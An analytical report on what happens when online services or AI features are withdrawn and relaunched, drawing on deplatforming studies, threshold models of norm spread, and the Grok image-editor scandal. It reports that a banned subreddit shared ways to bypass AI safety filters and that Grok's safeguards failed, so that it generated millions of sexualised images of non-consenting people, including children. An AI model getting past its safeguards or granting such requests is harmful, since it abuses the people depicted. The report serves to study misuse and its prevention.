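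If something similar happens with AI, a user who uses a tool with weaker rules while the original is withdrawn may come back expecting the original to do the same things. Nobody has tested this. To reduce spillback on Reddit, Russo and colleagues suggest that banning such a community could be combined with penalties for its members, such as making their posts less visible.

### How a sudden block can open other doors

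Blocking a service across a whole country gives people who are used to it a reason to get circumvention software. That software usually works for other blocked services too, so people who get it to keep using one service gain access to many others. In a 2018 study of China, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts called this a gateway effect.

China blocked Instagram without warning on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In Hobbs and Roberts' sample, the number of people posting on Instagram from mainland China each day fell by 47%. The 53% who continued needed circumvention software, which also gave them access to Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009. New Twitter accounts from China rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers or athletes, so they had not come for politics, but some soon began to discuss the protests.

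Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute, and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italy with a synthetic control made from other EU countries. On the first working day of the block, Google searches in Italy about circumvention software were 52 points above the synthetic control's estimate on a 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of the hard-to-block version of one anonymity tool rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary version hardly changed.

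The index measures relative interest, so it can't show how many Italians got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that programmers in Italy who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered. They think the programmers lost time looking for a way back to ChatGPT. The recovery is consistent with that explanation, but also with programmers going back to working without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky did not examine whether Italians went on to use other blocked services, which is the part of the gateway effect that matters most for misuse.

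Blocking an AI image tool might lead fewer people to use circumvention software than blocking Instagram did. Someone who wants an edited picture can often switch to another company's tool, while a person's friends on Instagram are hard to replace. People who do get circumvention software will probably keep it, so they could still reach other blocked sites after the block on the image tool is lifted.

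The gateway effect is an argument for withdrawing a feature gradually, so that users can adjust their habits. The history of r/The_Donald supports a quick withdrawal instead, because its moderators used the months between the quarantine and the restriction to prepare a new site. The choice may depend on whether a company is more worried about many individual users or one organised group.

### The ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

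Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), the subreddit had over 229,000 users and was devoted to bypassing the safety filters of AI systems. Some of this activity was harmless, but Reddit users also exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a WIRED investigation into that discussion, which has since been deleted.

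No published study has shown how the ban affected misuse. Simply comparing public discussion before and after the ban would not isolate its effect, because X made such attempts punishable under its rules at the same time. People may also have stopped discussing their attempts publicly without making fewer of them.

The earlier cases suggest that most casual readers will leave, while a smaller and more committed group continues elsewhere. That would be a clear improvement for most forums, but less clearly so for a forum that spreads methods, because one skilled person can supply many others and AI companies can no longer read there about the weaknesses in their own filters. Those companies are best placed to measure the effect, since they can check their records to see whether attempts to get past the filters fell after 18 December.

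## What happens when a closed service or banned user comes back?

A company deciding whether to relaunch a service needs to compare how much misuse there would be if it returned with how much there would be if it stayed closed. Researchers usually compare misuse after the return with misuse before the closure, which can give a different answer. Suppose people misused a service 100 times a week before it closed, then misused other services 70 times a week while it was closed. After it reopened, they misused it 50 times a week and the other services 40 times, for a total of 90. That is 10 fewer than before the closure but 20 more than if the service had stayed closed.

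The best-studied returns involve a harassment forum, services that sell cyberattacks, and a social network. None of them was an AI product.

### A forum that reopened unchanged

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms publish private information about people they dislike and harass them. Many of their targets are transgender, disabled or autistic, and some have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false police report about a Canadian trans activist, who then started a Twitter campaign to make technology companies stop serving the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) covers what happened until the end of 2022.

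Cloudflare, which shielded the forum from attacks meant to overload it, withdrew on 3 September. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. By 18 September none of the forum's addresses worked. The operator restored it on 27 September. It went offline for another week in October when a major internet carrier blocked it, and the operator restored it again on 30 October.

Publicity after Cloudflare withdrew briefly raised searches for Kiwi Farms sevenfold and visits by at least half, but both fell within days. During the outages, members moved to the forum's Telegram channels, then quickly returned when the forum came back. There was no significant change on the main rival forum. At the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits on Kiwi Farms were roughly half their earlier levels.

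Vu and colleagues report that half of the core members, the 9% who had written about 80% of all posts, stayed, while 87% of casual members left. Both figures exaggerate the losses because they count everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013, and many of those people must have stopped years before the campaign. Returning core members wrote about three posts a day, down from 3.5, and returning casual members still wrote about two, so posting fell mainly because there were fewer people.

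The paper's own counts suggest that the disruption did not draw in many newcomers, although the paper concludes that it did. The forum gained about 1,900 new posters in the seven weeks before the campaign, or some 250 a week, and 1,571 new usernames from 3 September to the end of the year, or about 90 a week. Curious people visited, but fewer than before began to post, partly because the forum was often offline.

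The newcomers who did join were more abusive at first. Their posts became two to two and a half times as toxic in the two weeks after Cloudflare withdrew, and their threatening language roughly doubled just after the forum's first return. Their scores later fell to match older members'. They may have calmed down as the dispute faded, or the angriest may have lost interest.

None of this shows how much harassment the campaign prevented, since Vu and colleagues had no data on what members did to people offline. The number of victims may not have halved along with the number of posts. Activity on the forum also returned to its earlier level at some point after the study period. The forum went through further interruptions and in mid-2023 moved mostly to the dark web, which requires special software to reach.

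### Attack services that reopened at new addresses

For a few dollars a month, customers of a DDoS-for-hire service can flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers with little technical skill. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of seizures by American, British and Dutch police. The first wave took down about half of the services then operating.

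| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fall of 20–40%, gone within about six weeks | No clear change |

Nine of the second wave's 11 targets had already survived the first, which helps explain why the second wave looks like a complete failure. The operators most likely to give up had already quit in December. At least two of them had tried to sell their websites or software or looked for other programming work, and one wrote that the income was too risky.

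Most returning services kept nearly the same name and announced their new address on Telegram. Many also required customers to register again, and some offered extra subscription days as compensation. Even so, many customers did not follow. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave, and their replacements settled at about 5,000.

That is a fall of 75–80%, slightly less than the 80–90% that Vu and colleagues report. It includes the visits lost by the 23 services that never returned. If the 25 that came back had received half of the original visits, they lost only 50–60% of their own. Customers had trouble finding them because a large directory of such services had closed and the services had nearly vanished from search engines. Three quarters of the internet addresses that sent requests to a seized site sent them to only one, which suggests that many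 customers knew of no other.

A service can keep more of its customers if it makes returning easier for them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one service was back among the million most visited websites within three days of an earlier round of seizures in December 2018. Its operator had bought the new address six months in advance, and customers' old logins still worked. This was the only successful return the researchers identified, so it may be unusual.

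Attacks recovered even though visits to the replacements did not. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such services report, survived both waves, and new small ones opened. Some of the drop in December was probably seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas, so the seizures may have prevented fewer attacks than the table suggests. If the same thing happened with AI, a company could relaunch a feature and record little misuse in it while the number of abusive pictures online did not fall.

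### Parler's closure

Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January. Parler returned in February with stricter rules. Separate studies examined the weeks it was closed and the year after it reopened.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used records from people who had agreed to let a research company track their devices. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler. The closure changed the chance that a Parler user would visit each kind of site on a given day as follows:

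| Sites visited | On a computer | On a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| Any fringe network, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

This result is less encouraging than those for the Reddit communities that moved to their own websites and lost more than half of their daily posts. One reason may be that the Reddit studies followed each community to a single new site and counted only posts, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at ten alternatives and included people who only read. Another may be that users had several working substitutes on the day Parler closed.

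The study measured visits, so it doesn't show whether people wrote or saw more abuse on the other networks. The sample included so few Parler users that the study could also have missed a modest overall rise or fall. The comparison ends on 25 February, so it can't show whether people left Gab and Rumble once they could use Parler again.

### Parler after it reopened

*Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2023) covers posts from about the first 11 months after Parler's return. The researchers started with a sample of 4 million earlier users and could collect new posts from 432,654 of them, or 11%. The others had stopped posting, changed their name, deleted their account or made it private. Parler estimated in January 2022 that it had 700,000 to 1 million active users, compared with about 2.3 million a day just before the shutdown.

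Posts on Parler were less abusive after it came back. Before the closure, Parler posts scored higher than a random sample of tweets on every kind of abuse that the researchers measured with automatic scoring software. After the return, that gap shrank by 77% for general toxicity, 55% for insults and 26% for threats, according to the paper's estimates.

Kumarswamy and colleagues credit the stricter rules for the improvement, and these probably helped, but there are other possible explanations. The earlier posts may have come from the whole sample, not just the people who were still active afterwards. If so, the departure of the most abusive users would lower the average level of abuse even if nobody else changed. The researchers also saw only what was still on the site. If moderators removed insults before the researchers collected the posts, visible misuse could have fallen even if users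 were as abusive as before.

Twitter is also an imperfect comparison. The earlier period included a presidential election and its aftermath, which probably stirred up Parler's users more than a random sample of people tweeting in English. Some of the decline on Parler may therefore reflect a calmer political period.

Users' choice of news sources changed less clearly. They shared fewer links to conspiracy and pseudoscience sites but more to other sources that a media-rating service classed as questionable. Stricter rules may have made people more polite without changing what they believed or wanted to spread.

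Together, the two Parler studies suggest that a moderated return could be better than a permanent closure. If people spent the closure on networks with looser rules and then came back to a stricter Parler, reopening may have reduced abuse overall. Nobody has tested this by following the same people before, during and after the closure.

### The amnesty on Twitter

On 24 November 2022 Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, announced an amnesty for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent "egregious spam". According to the Associated Press article *Musk says granting 'amnesty' to suspended Twitter accounts* (2022), 72% of voters in his online poll had supported the idea, while safety experts predicted more harassment and hate speech.

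The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, monitored 65 prominent reinstated Twitter accounts for five weeks in early 2023. Its report *Threads of Hate* says that the accounts rarely posted openly antisemitic material, but their followers did so in the replies, where the ADL's software flagged 187 posts. Twitter suspended three of the accounts again, one after reports that its owner had asked a minor for nude photographs.

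The report plausibly describes the accounts as gathering places for hate, but it has no figures from before the suspensions or from similar accounts that Twitter never suspended. It also found more than 5,000 antisemitic posts by the accounts' followers in February alone. Most of the followers' antisemitic posts were therefore outside the reply threads, and the followers might have posted their replies elsewhere if Twitter had kept the 65 accounts closed.

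A larger sample would not solve the problem by itself. Musk loosened Twitter's moderation while reinstating thousands of accounts, so a returning user who behaved worse may have been responding to the new rules. Even the overall trend is disputed, since the company says hate speech fell after Musk took over and outside researchers say it rose. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* points out that both may be correct. The company says it limits the reach of such posts without always removing them, so people could post more hate speech while fewer users see it.

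### Users who return from a suspension

Ordinary suspensions offer better evidence because the rules stay roughly the same while the user is away. *I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined Twitter accounts that had posted about India's 2019 election. Of 56,927 accounts under suspension on 29 June 2019, 1,626 were active again by 8 October. The researchers compared tweets from before and after 29 June for the 688 accounts that had posted in both halves of the year. They report that tweets per account fell by 54%, which they take as a sign of less spam, while the content hardly changed.

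The fall is probably at least partly an artefact. All these accounts were still suspended on 29 June, and some may have stayed suspended until early October, leaving them unable to tweet for up to 14 of the 26 weeks in the second period. The totals in the paper also show a smaller fall of 35%. The finding about content is more useful, but Kapoor and colleagues measured emotion and sentiment in English tweets, not whether the tweets broke the rules. Twitter had also suspended some accounts by mistake, so their owners had no bad behaviour to change.

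Wikipedia's records provide more direct evidence, because its volunteer moderators log every block and the reason for it. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) studied 6,026 editors whom moderators had temporarily blocked for the first time, for offences such as personal attacks and harassment. Within six months, moderators had blocked 38.5% of them again, 15.4% in the first week. The paper's introduction gives a six-month figure of 18%, so the exact rate is uncertain. In the same six months, 30% stopped taking part in discussions, a third of them during the block.

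Longer blocks drove more people away but did not reduce reoffending among those who came back. Moderators may give longer blocks to the people they trust least, which could hide some deterrent effect. Still, the result does not support the idea that people behave better simply because they have been away longer.

How people saw the block seemed to matter more. Editors were more likely to reoffend if they called it unfair and less likely if they apologised. Reoffending was also much rarer when a moderator ended the block early after an appeal, though some of that difference must come from moderators choosing to release the people who seemed most sincere. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had no comparison group of editors who committed similar offences but weren't blocked, so they can't say whether blocking made people behave better or worse than leaving them alone.

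### Restored and refounded subreddits

No published study has measured the effect of restoring a banned subreddit or releasing one from quarantine, though Reddit would be the obvious place to study returns. This is the largest gap in the evidence on what an AI relaunch does. Studies of other services can show how people behaved after a return, but not whether the return changed their behavior.

There is a little evidence on communities that members rebuilt under another name. After Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017, many of its members gathered in r/Braincels. Russo and colleagues write that the new subreddit gave them continuity and that they kept their antisocial habits. Former members of r/fatpeoplehate, whose replacement subreddits soon closed, used far fewer hate words after the ban. The contrast suggests that a ban has less effect when members can rebuild their community on the same site,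 but the two groups differed in many other ways, and the studies measured different things.

### Why some services recover more than others

A closure seems to do most damage when users don't know where to go or whether the service will last. Its length explains little. In early 2017 the owner of Kiwi Farms shut it for 19 days because people were harassing his family, and the forum kept growing afterwards. The two complete outages in 2022 lasted only about a week each, but activity halved. The later disruption went on for months, with changing addresses and no certainty that the forum would survive, so people had more reason to give up. The attack services were typically back within a day and still lost most of their visitors.

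When an AI company withdraws its own feature, users usually know where it will reappear, still have their accounts, and learn from news coverage when it is back. Recovery could therefore be faster and more complete than it was for these services.

Recovery also depends on who stays to run the service and contribute to it. Kiwi Farms had an operator who kept finding new suppliers and a core of members who wrote most of the posts. On Wikipedia, the most active editors were the least likely to leave during a block and more likely to offend again soon after it ended. Committed misusers of an AI feature may likewise be among the first to return, and unlike forum members, they don't need others to return with them.

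How people behave after a service returns may depend most on whether the service has changed. Kiwi Farms returned with the same purpose and operator, and its older members soon posted much as before. The restored Twitter accounts returned to the same site, and the content of their tweets hardly changed. Parler returned with stricter rules, and its posts became less toxic. This pattern supports changing an AI feature before bringing it back, but the evidence that changes help comes only from Parler, which had also lost a large share of its users.

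## When does misuse of a relaunched feature become normal?

A company could relaunch the same tool for two similar groups of users and find that misuse stays rare in one but becomes common in the other. Threshold models offer one explanation. In these models, people differ in how many others they must see doing something before they do it too, and small differences in these thresholds can lead to very different results.

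### One person in a crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people riot.

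If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. Likewise, widespread misuse of an AI feature doesn't prove that most users were eager to misuse it.

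Chance can have the same effect as swapping one person. Suppose that each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large city, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only that person riots. About half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even though they come from the same population as the others.

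### Stable levels and tipping points

Granovetter's model follows a simple rule:

x(t + 1) = F(x(t))

For misuse, x(t) is the share of users who misuse a tool at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 10% of users misuse the tool this week, everyone with a threshold of 10% or less will misuse it next week.

Take an invented tool with 1,000 users. Thirty of them misuse it whatever others do, 370 misuse it once they see 10% of users doing so, and 600 never misuse it. The rule then gives:

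| Share of users misusing the tool now | Share misusing it at the next step |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 3% |
| 10% or more | 40% |

Misuse can settle at 3% or at 40%. Both levels are stable, meaning that misuse returns to them after a small disturbance. The tipping point between them is 10%. If misuse rose from 3% to 8%, it would fall back to 3%, but if it rose to 12%, it would keep climbing to 40%.

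The example assumes that users stop misusing the feature when the share of users they see misusing it falls below their threshold. In Granovetter's basic version, nobody leaves a riot after joining it.

The sudden jump doesn't depend on having only three types of user. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people rioted. Just above that value, nearly everyone did. The average threshold was the same in both cases, so a survey of people's average willingness to riot would not have revealed the difference.

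### Who gets access first

Suppose the company first readmits 250 of the 1,000 users at random. The group will contain seven or eight of the 30 people who misuse the tool regardless, so about 3% misuse it and the misuse doesn't spread. When the company readmits the other 750, misuse stays at 3%.

If the company instead readmits the 250 people keenest to have the tool back, they may include all 30. That is 12% of the group, above the tipping point. If the other 220 are typical of the remaining users, about 84 of them have a threshold of 10% and start misusing the tool too, which brings misuse in the group to about 46%. When the company readmits everyone else, these 114 misusers make up 11.4% of the 1,000 users. This is still above the tipping point, so misuse climbs to 40%.

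If the company had readmitted all 1,000 people on the same day, misuse would have stayed at 3%. Admitting users in stages can therefore cause a problem that a full relaunch would have avoided, if the first stage attracts people who are more likely to misuse the feature. A waiting list or a paid tier might attract such people.

### What users can see

Whether a person's threshold is met depends on what they see or believe others do. If everything users make with the tool stays private, nobody's threshold of 10% is met, and only the original 30 misuse it. Granovetter described the same effect with a useful practice, contraception, among villagers who hide their use of it. Enough of them may have adopted it to persuade the rest, but the rest don't know. Secrecy would likewise hold back misuse of the tool, but it would not stop the original 30, and news reports could still convince other users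 that misuse is common.

A public feed can have the opposite effect. Suppose each user makes the same number of pictures, and people post a tenth of the abusive ones but only 2% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier example. The 30 users would then produce about 13% of the pictures in the feed. If the 370 judged by the feed, they would think that misuse had passed 10% and would join in.

Once misuse has reached 40%, a filter must hide more than 75% of it to bring it back down. Hiding exactly 75% would leave 10% visible, which is enough for the 370 to continue their misuse. If users judge by the share of abusive pictures in the feed, the filter must hide more than 83%, because removing pictures also makes the feed smaller.

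After the 370 have stopped, the company could switch the filter off without restarting the spread, since only 3% of users would still be misusing the tool. This assumes that users stop as readily as they started. If they have formed a habit or come to enjoy the results, they may carry on even when they no longer see others misuse the tool.

### Why misuse can outlast its cause

A temporary event can push misuse past the tipping point and have a lasting effect. Suppose news coverage attracts 100 extra people to the tool for a week, and all of them misuse it. With the original 30, they make up 130 of 1,100 users, or 11.8%, so the 370 join in. When the visitors leave, 400 of the 1,000 regular users are still misusing the tool, which is enough for the misuse to continue.

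A norm can survive even when most people who follow it dislike it. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. *Modelling social norms*, a review of mathematical models, lists several ways this can happen. People hide their real views, wrongly believe they are in the minority, or punish others for breaking a norm they themselves dislike. In a group chat where members applaud each new abusive picture, some may keep applauding for the same reasons after they stop enjoying the pictures.

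### Committed minorities

The clearest experimental evidence for tipping points comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if not. Each group soon agreed on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

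In the five groups where these people made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members switched, and in some groups all of them did. One group where the new name caught on had just one more of these people than a group where it didn't.

The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in this experiment lay between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. A later modelling paper, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), puts the typical range at 20–30%, depending on who meets whom and how much they remember.

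The figure is a poor guide to AI misuse. Participants lost money whenever they used a different name from their partner, so they had a strong reason to adopt whichever name was becoming common. An AI user gains much less from copying others, and can make an abusive picture even when nobody else is making any. The choice of name was also not a moral one, whereas many users, like the 600 in the example, would refuse to fake an intimate picture however common it became.

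### When a norm fails to tip

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied how long a norm survives after people stop wanting it. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, members met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, each person's reward switched to favour green, and everyone knew this. But when two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for the one who chose the rarer colour, so the first people to switch lost the most.

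The researchers calculated the share of the group that had to switch before it paid the rest to follow:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of switching / maximum penalty)

If the benefit is 40% of the maximum penalty, for example, the threshold is 30%. The model predicted that groups would abandon blue when the threshold was below about 35% and keep it when the threshold was higher. The main results were:

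| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members chose the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

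The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. This is good evidence that thresholds can explain when a norm changes, at least when researchers know what everyone stands to gain and lose, as they did here because they set those amounts themselves.

Members who chose their own penalties could have kept them low to make switching easier. Instead they raised them over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a messy transition, and so got stuck with a colour that hardly anyone wanted. The poll helped more than faster feedback because it revealed what people preferred. Feedback showed only that they were still choosing blue, which discouraged those who might have moved first.

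These results suggest that a community could keep misusing a tool after many members have tired of it, and that learning how others really feel might end the misuse. But by the end of the experiment everyone gained from changing, whereas some people who misuse an AI tool want the pictures for their own sake. A poll of other members' views would give them no reason to stop.

### Common or accepted

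In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1996) gave an influential account of how approval can change. Many people follow a norm they don't believe in because they fear disapproval. When a few people challenge it openly, doing so becomes less risky for others, and more join in. At the tipping point, people who keep to the old norm are the ones who meet disapproval. Sunstein called a rapid shift of this kind a norm cascade and gave the fall of Communism as an example.

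This test of whether misuse has become normal is stricter than measuring the share of users who do it. In the example with 1,000 users, misuse could reach 40% while the other 600 still condemn it. But if the 400 have their own forum, everyone there misuses the tool, and a member who objects may be the one who gets mocked. So misuse can become normal in a small community long before it does among users as a whole.

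*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) supports this concern about small communities with a computer model of a norm that a few fanatics favour and the great majority oppose. The norm never took over when everyone could see everyone else, but it could take hold in one place and then spread when people could see only their immediate neighbours. An unpopular norm may therefore start more easily in a closed group than in a feed that all users share.

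Sunstein's account can explain sudden changes after they happen, but it is harder to test than Andreoni and colleagues' model because the private views that make a norm fragile are hidden beforehand. It also assumes that many people hold back only because they fear disapproval. That may be true of mild misuse, such as mocking pictures of politicians, but there is little reason to assume it of the most serious kinds.

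### Thresholds are hard to observe

A provider can't read users' thresholds from its records. If someone starts misusing a tool when 12% of others do, their threshold might be 12%, or it might be 5% if they were too busy to act sooner. Someone who never misuses it might have a threshold just above the highest level reached. Granovetter acknowledged that thresholds are difficult to measure before people act. He described a study of contraception in 23 Korean villages that estimated women's thresholds from their background. The threshold model predicted outcomes much better than ordinary methods when background explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when it explained less.

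In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) measured thresholds directly by asking 399 people whether they would enter a lottery if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had entered. Among those willing to enter at all, the average threshold was 0.3 peers when the chance of winning was 90%, and 1.8 peers when it was 50%. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) also found that thresholds depend strongly on what people are offered.

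A threshold measured before a withdrawal may therefore be out of date after the relaunch. If the new version makes more convincing pictures, users may need less encouragement from others to misuse it, so misuse could spread even when the amount users see would previously have been too low. However, the experiment used lotteries, which have no victims, so it can't show how large this change would be.

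People also don't obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person some chance of acting early or holding back, using this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here p is the probability of acting, and T (the person's threshold) and L (the current level) are percentages. Behaviour is more random when m is smaller. Randomness made cascades less sensitive to one missing person, because somebody else would usually act instead. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had a threshold of 0.

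In the example with 1,000 users, the safe level disappears when m is 0.2, one of the values that Macy and Evtushenko used. Each of the 370 then has about a 20% chance of misusing the tool when only 3% of users do. About 73 of them join the original 30, which takes misuse to 10%. It then rises to 22%, 37% and finally about 40%, even if the 600 never take part. Misuse therefore stays at 3% only if people wait until they have seen exactly enough of it, which few would do.

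### Some people count for more than one

The basic model gives everyone equal influence, but Granovetter showed how to give friends more by counting them twice. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and someone with a threshold of 50% has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined. With friends counted twice, the rioters number 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so that person joins too.

A celebrity may count for far more than two users. In the 1,000-user example, if one of the 30 had as much influence as 79 ordinary users, others would in effect see more than 10% of users misusing the feature, and misuse would spread to the 370. Elon Musk's posts may have triggered misuse of Grok's image editor in this way. So two relaunches with the same users and thresholds could end differently if a famous person took part in only one of them.

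### Sudden rises without a cascade

When it starts to rain, many people open their umbrellas at once, but few are copying one another. Granovetter took this example from Max Weber to show that a sudden change can have a common cause. An upgrade to an AI tool could likewise make misuse jump, even if no user has seen anyone else's pictures.

A large study of people changing platforms found few signs of thresholds. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on X, 18% of whom opened accounts on its rival Bluesky. They attributed 64% of these moves to a process in which each contact who moves independently raises a person's chance of moving. Outside events, such as the 2024 US election, accounted for 32%. Only 4% fitted a threshold pattern, in which people wait until several contacts have moved.

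These shares come from software the researchers trained on simulated moves, so they depend on how realistic the simulations were. Opening a Bluesky account was also easy and did not require leaving X, whereas people may want more reassurance before doing something others would condemn. But someone who makes an abusive picture privately does not risk their reputation.

Quelle and colleagues also compared people whose contacts had moved with similar people whose contacts had not. Among those with three or more contacts who had just moved, up to 93% of the apparent influence came from similarity between people and their contacts.

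If misuse spreads mainly through single contacts, there is no 10% threshold to stay below. Each visible case adds some risk, and misuse keeps growing only if each misuser draws in more than one other person on average. Abusive players in Call of Duty drew in far fewer than that. With this kind of spread, a filter that hid half of the abusive pictures would still prevent some misuse, whereas in the 1,000-user example it would leave misuse at 40%.

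## What happened when Grok's image editor was restricted?

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its image editor provides the best-measured case of AI misuse before and after a restriction. Researchers and journalists counted the editor's images at the height of a scandal in January 2026, after Musk's social network X began to limit the tool, and again in February and March.

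The restriction of Grok's image editor only partly fits the pattern of withdrawal and relaunch. X added a new editing feature in December 2025, months after Grok had started to refuse the most obvious abusive requests. In January 2026, X and xAI restricted some ways of using the editor and left others open.

People can use Grok in three ways, as the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) explains. They can mention the @Grok account under a post on X, and any picture it makes in reply is public by default. They can also use a Grok chat inside X, or Grok's own app and website. With either of these, other people see a picture only if the user shares it. Nearly all the published counts cover the public account.

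### The earlier fix and the new button

The @Grok account could generate images from March 2025 and edit photographs from about April. In May an investigative report showed that the account was undressing people in photographs on request and posting the results publicly. Grok then began to decline similar requests, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. In July xAI gave Grok a stronger image model that was better at keeping faces recognisable, and in August it added a "spicy mode" for adult content.

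On 23 and 24 December X put an "Edit image" button on pictures, including those posted by other people. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. But the images that researchers later counted came from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photographs since the spring. Abusive requests to that account seem to have begun succeeding more often. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December Grok apparently began granting many requests to modify other people's pictures.

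Outsiders don't know why the refusals stopped working. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round the safeguards. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, disputes this because simple, direct requests were enough to get past them. Perhaps the refusals introduced in May covered only some requests, or the new model undid them.

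Misuse was growing before Musk took part. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and traced the first successful request of the new wave to 17 December, a week before the button appeared. Such a search misses deleted posts, so the wave may have begun earlier. Requests increased on 27 December, and by 30 December there were hundreds. The companies say they started investigating on 28 December. On the same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls.

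### More than 4.4 million images in nine days

On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images posted by the @Grok account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

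Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model looked for women, the other judged whether the image was sexual, and people checked some of the results. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women, a share that comes to about 1.8 million images over the full nine days.

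The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised images of men, women or children, and estimated from this that there were about 3 million such images in total, according to results reproduced in The Decoder.

Sampling error with 20,000 images is less than one percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap between 41% and 65%. The Center included men, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. Neither percentage is a misuse rate as defined here, because some people asked for such pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

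The Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise. It comes from 101 images in the sample, so sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

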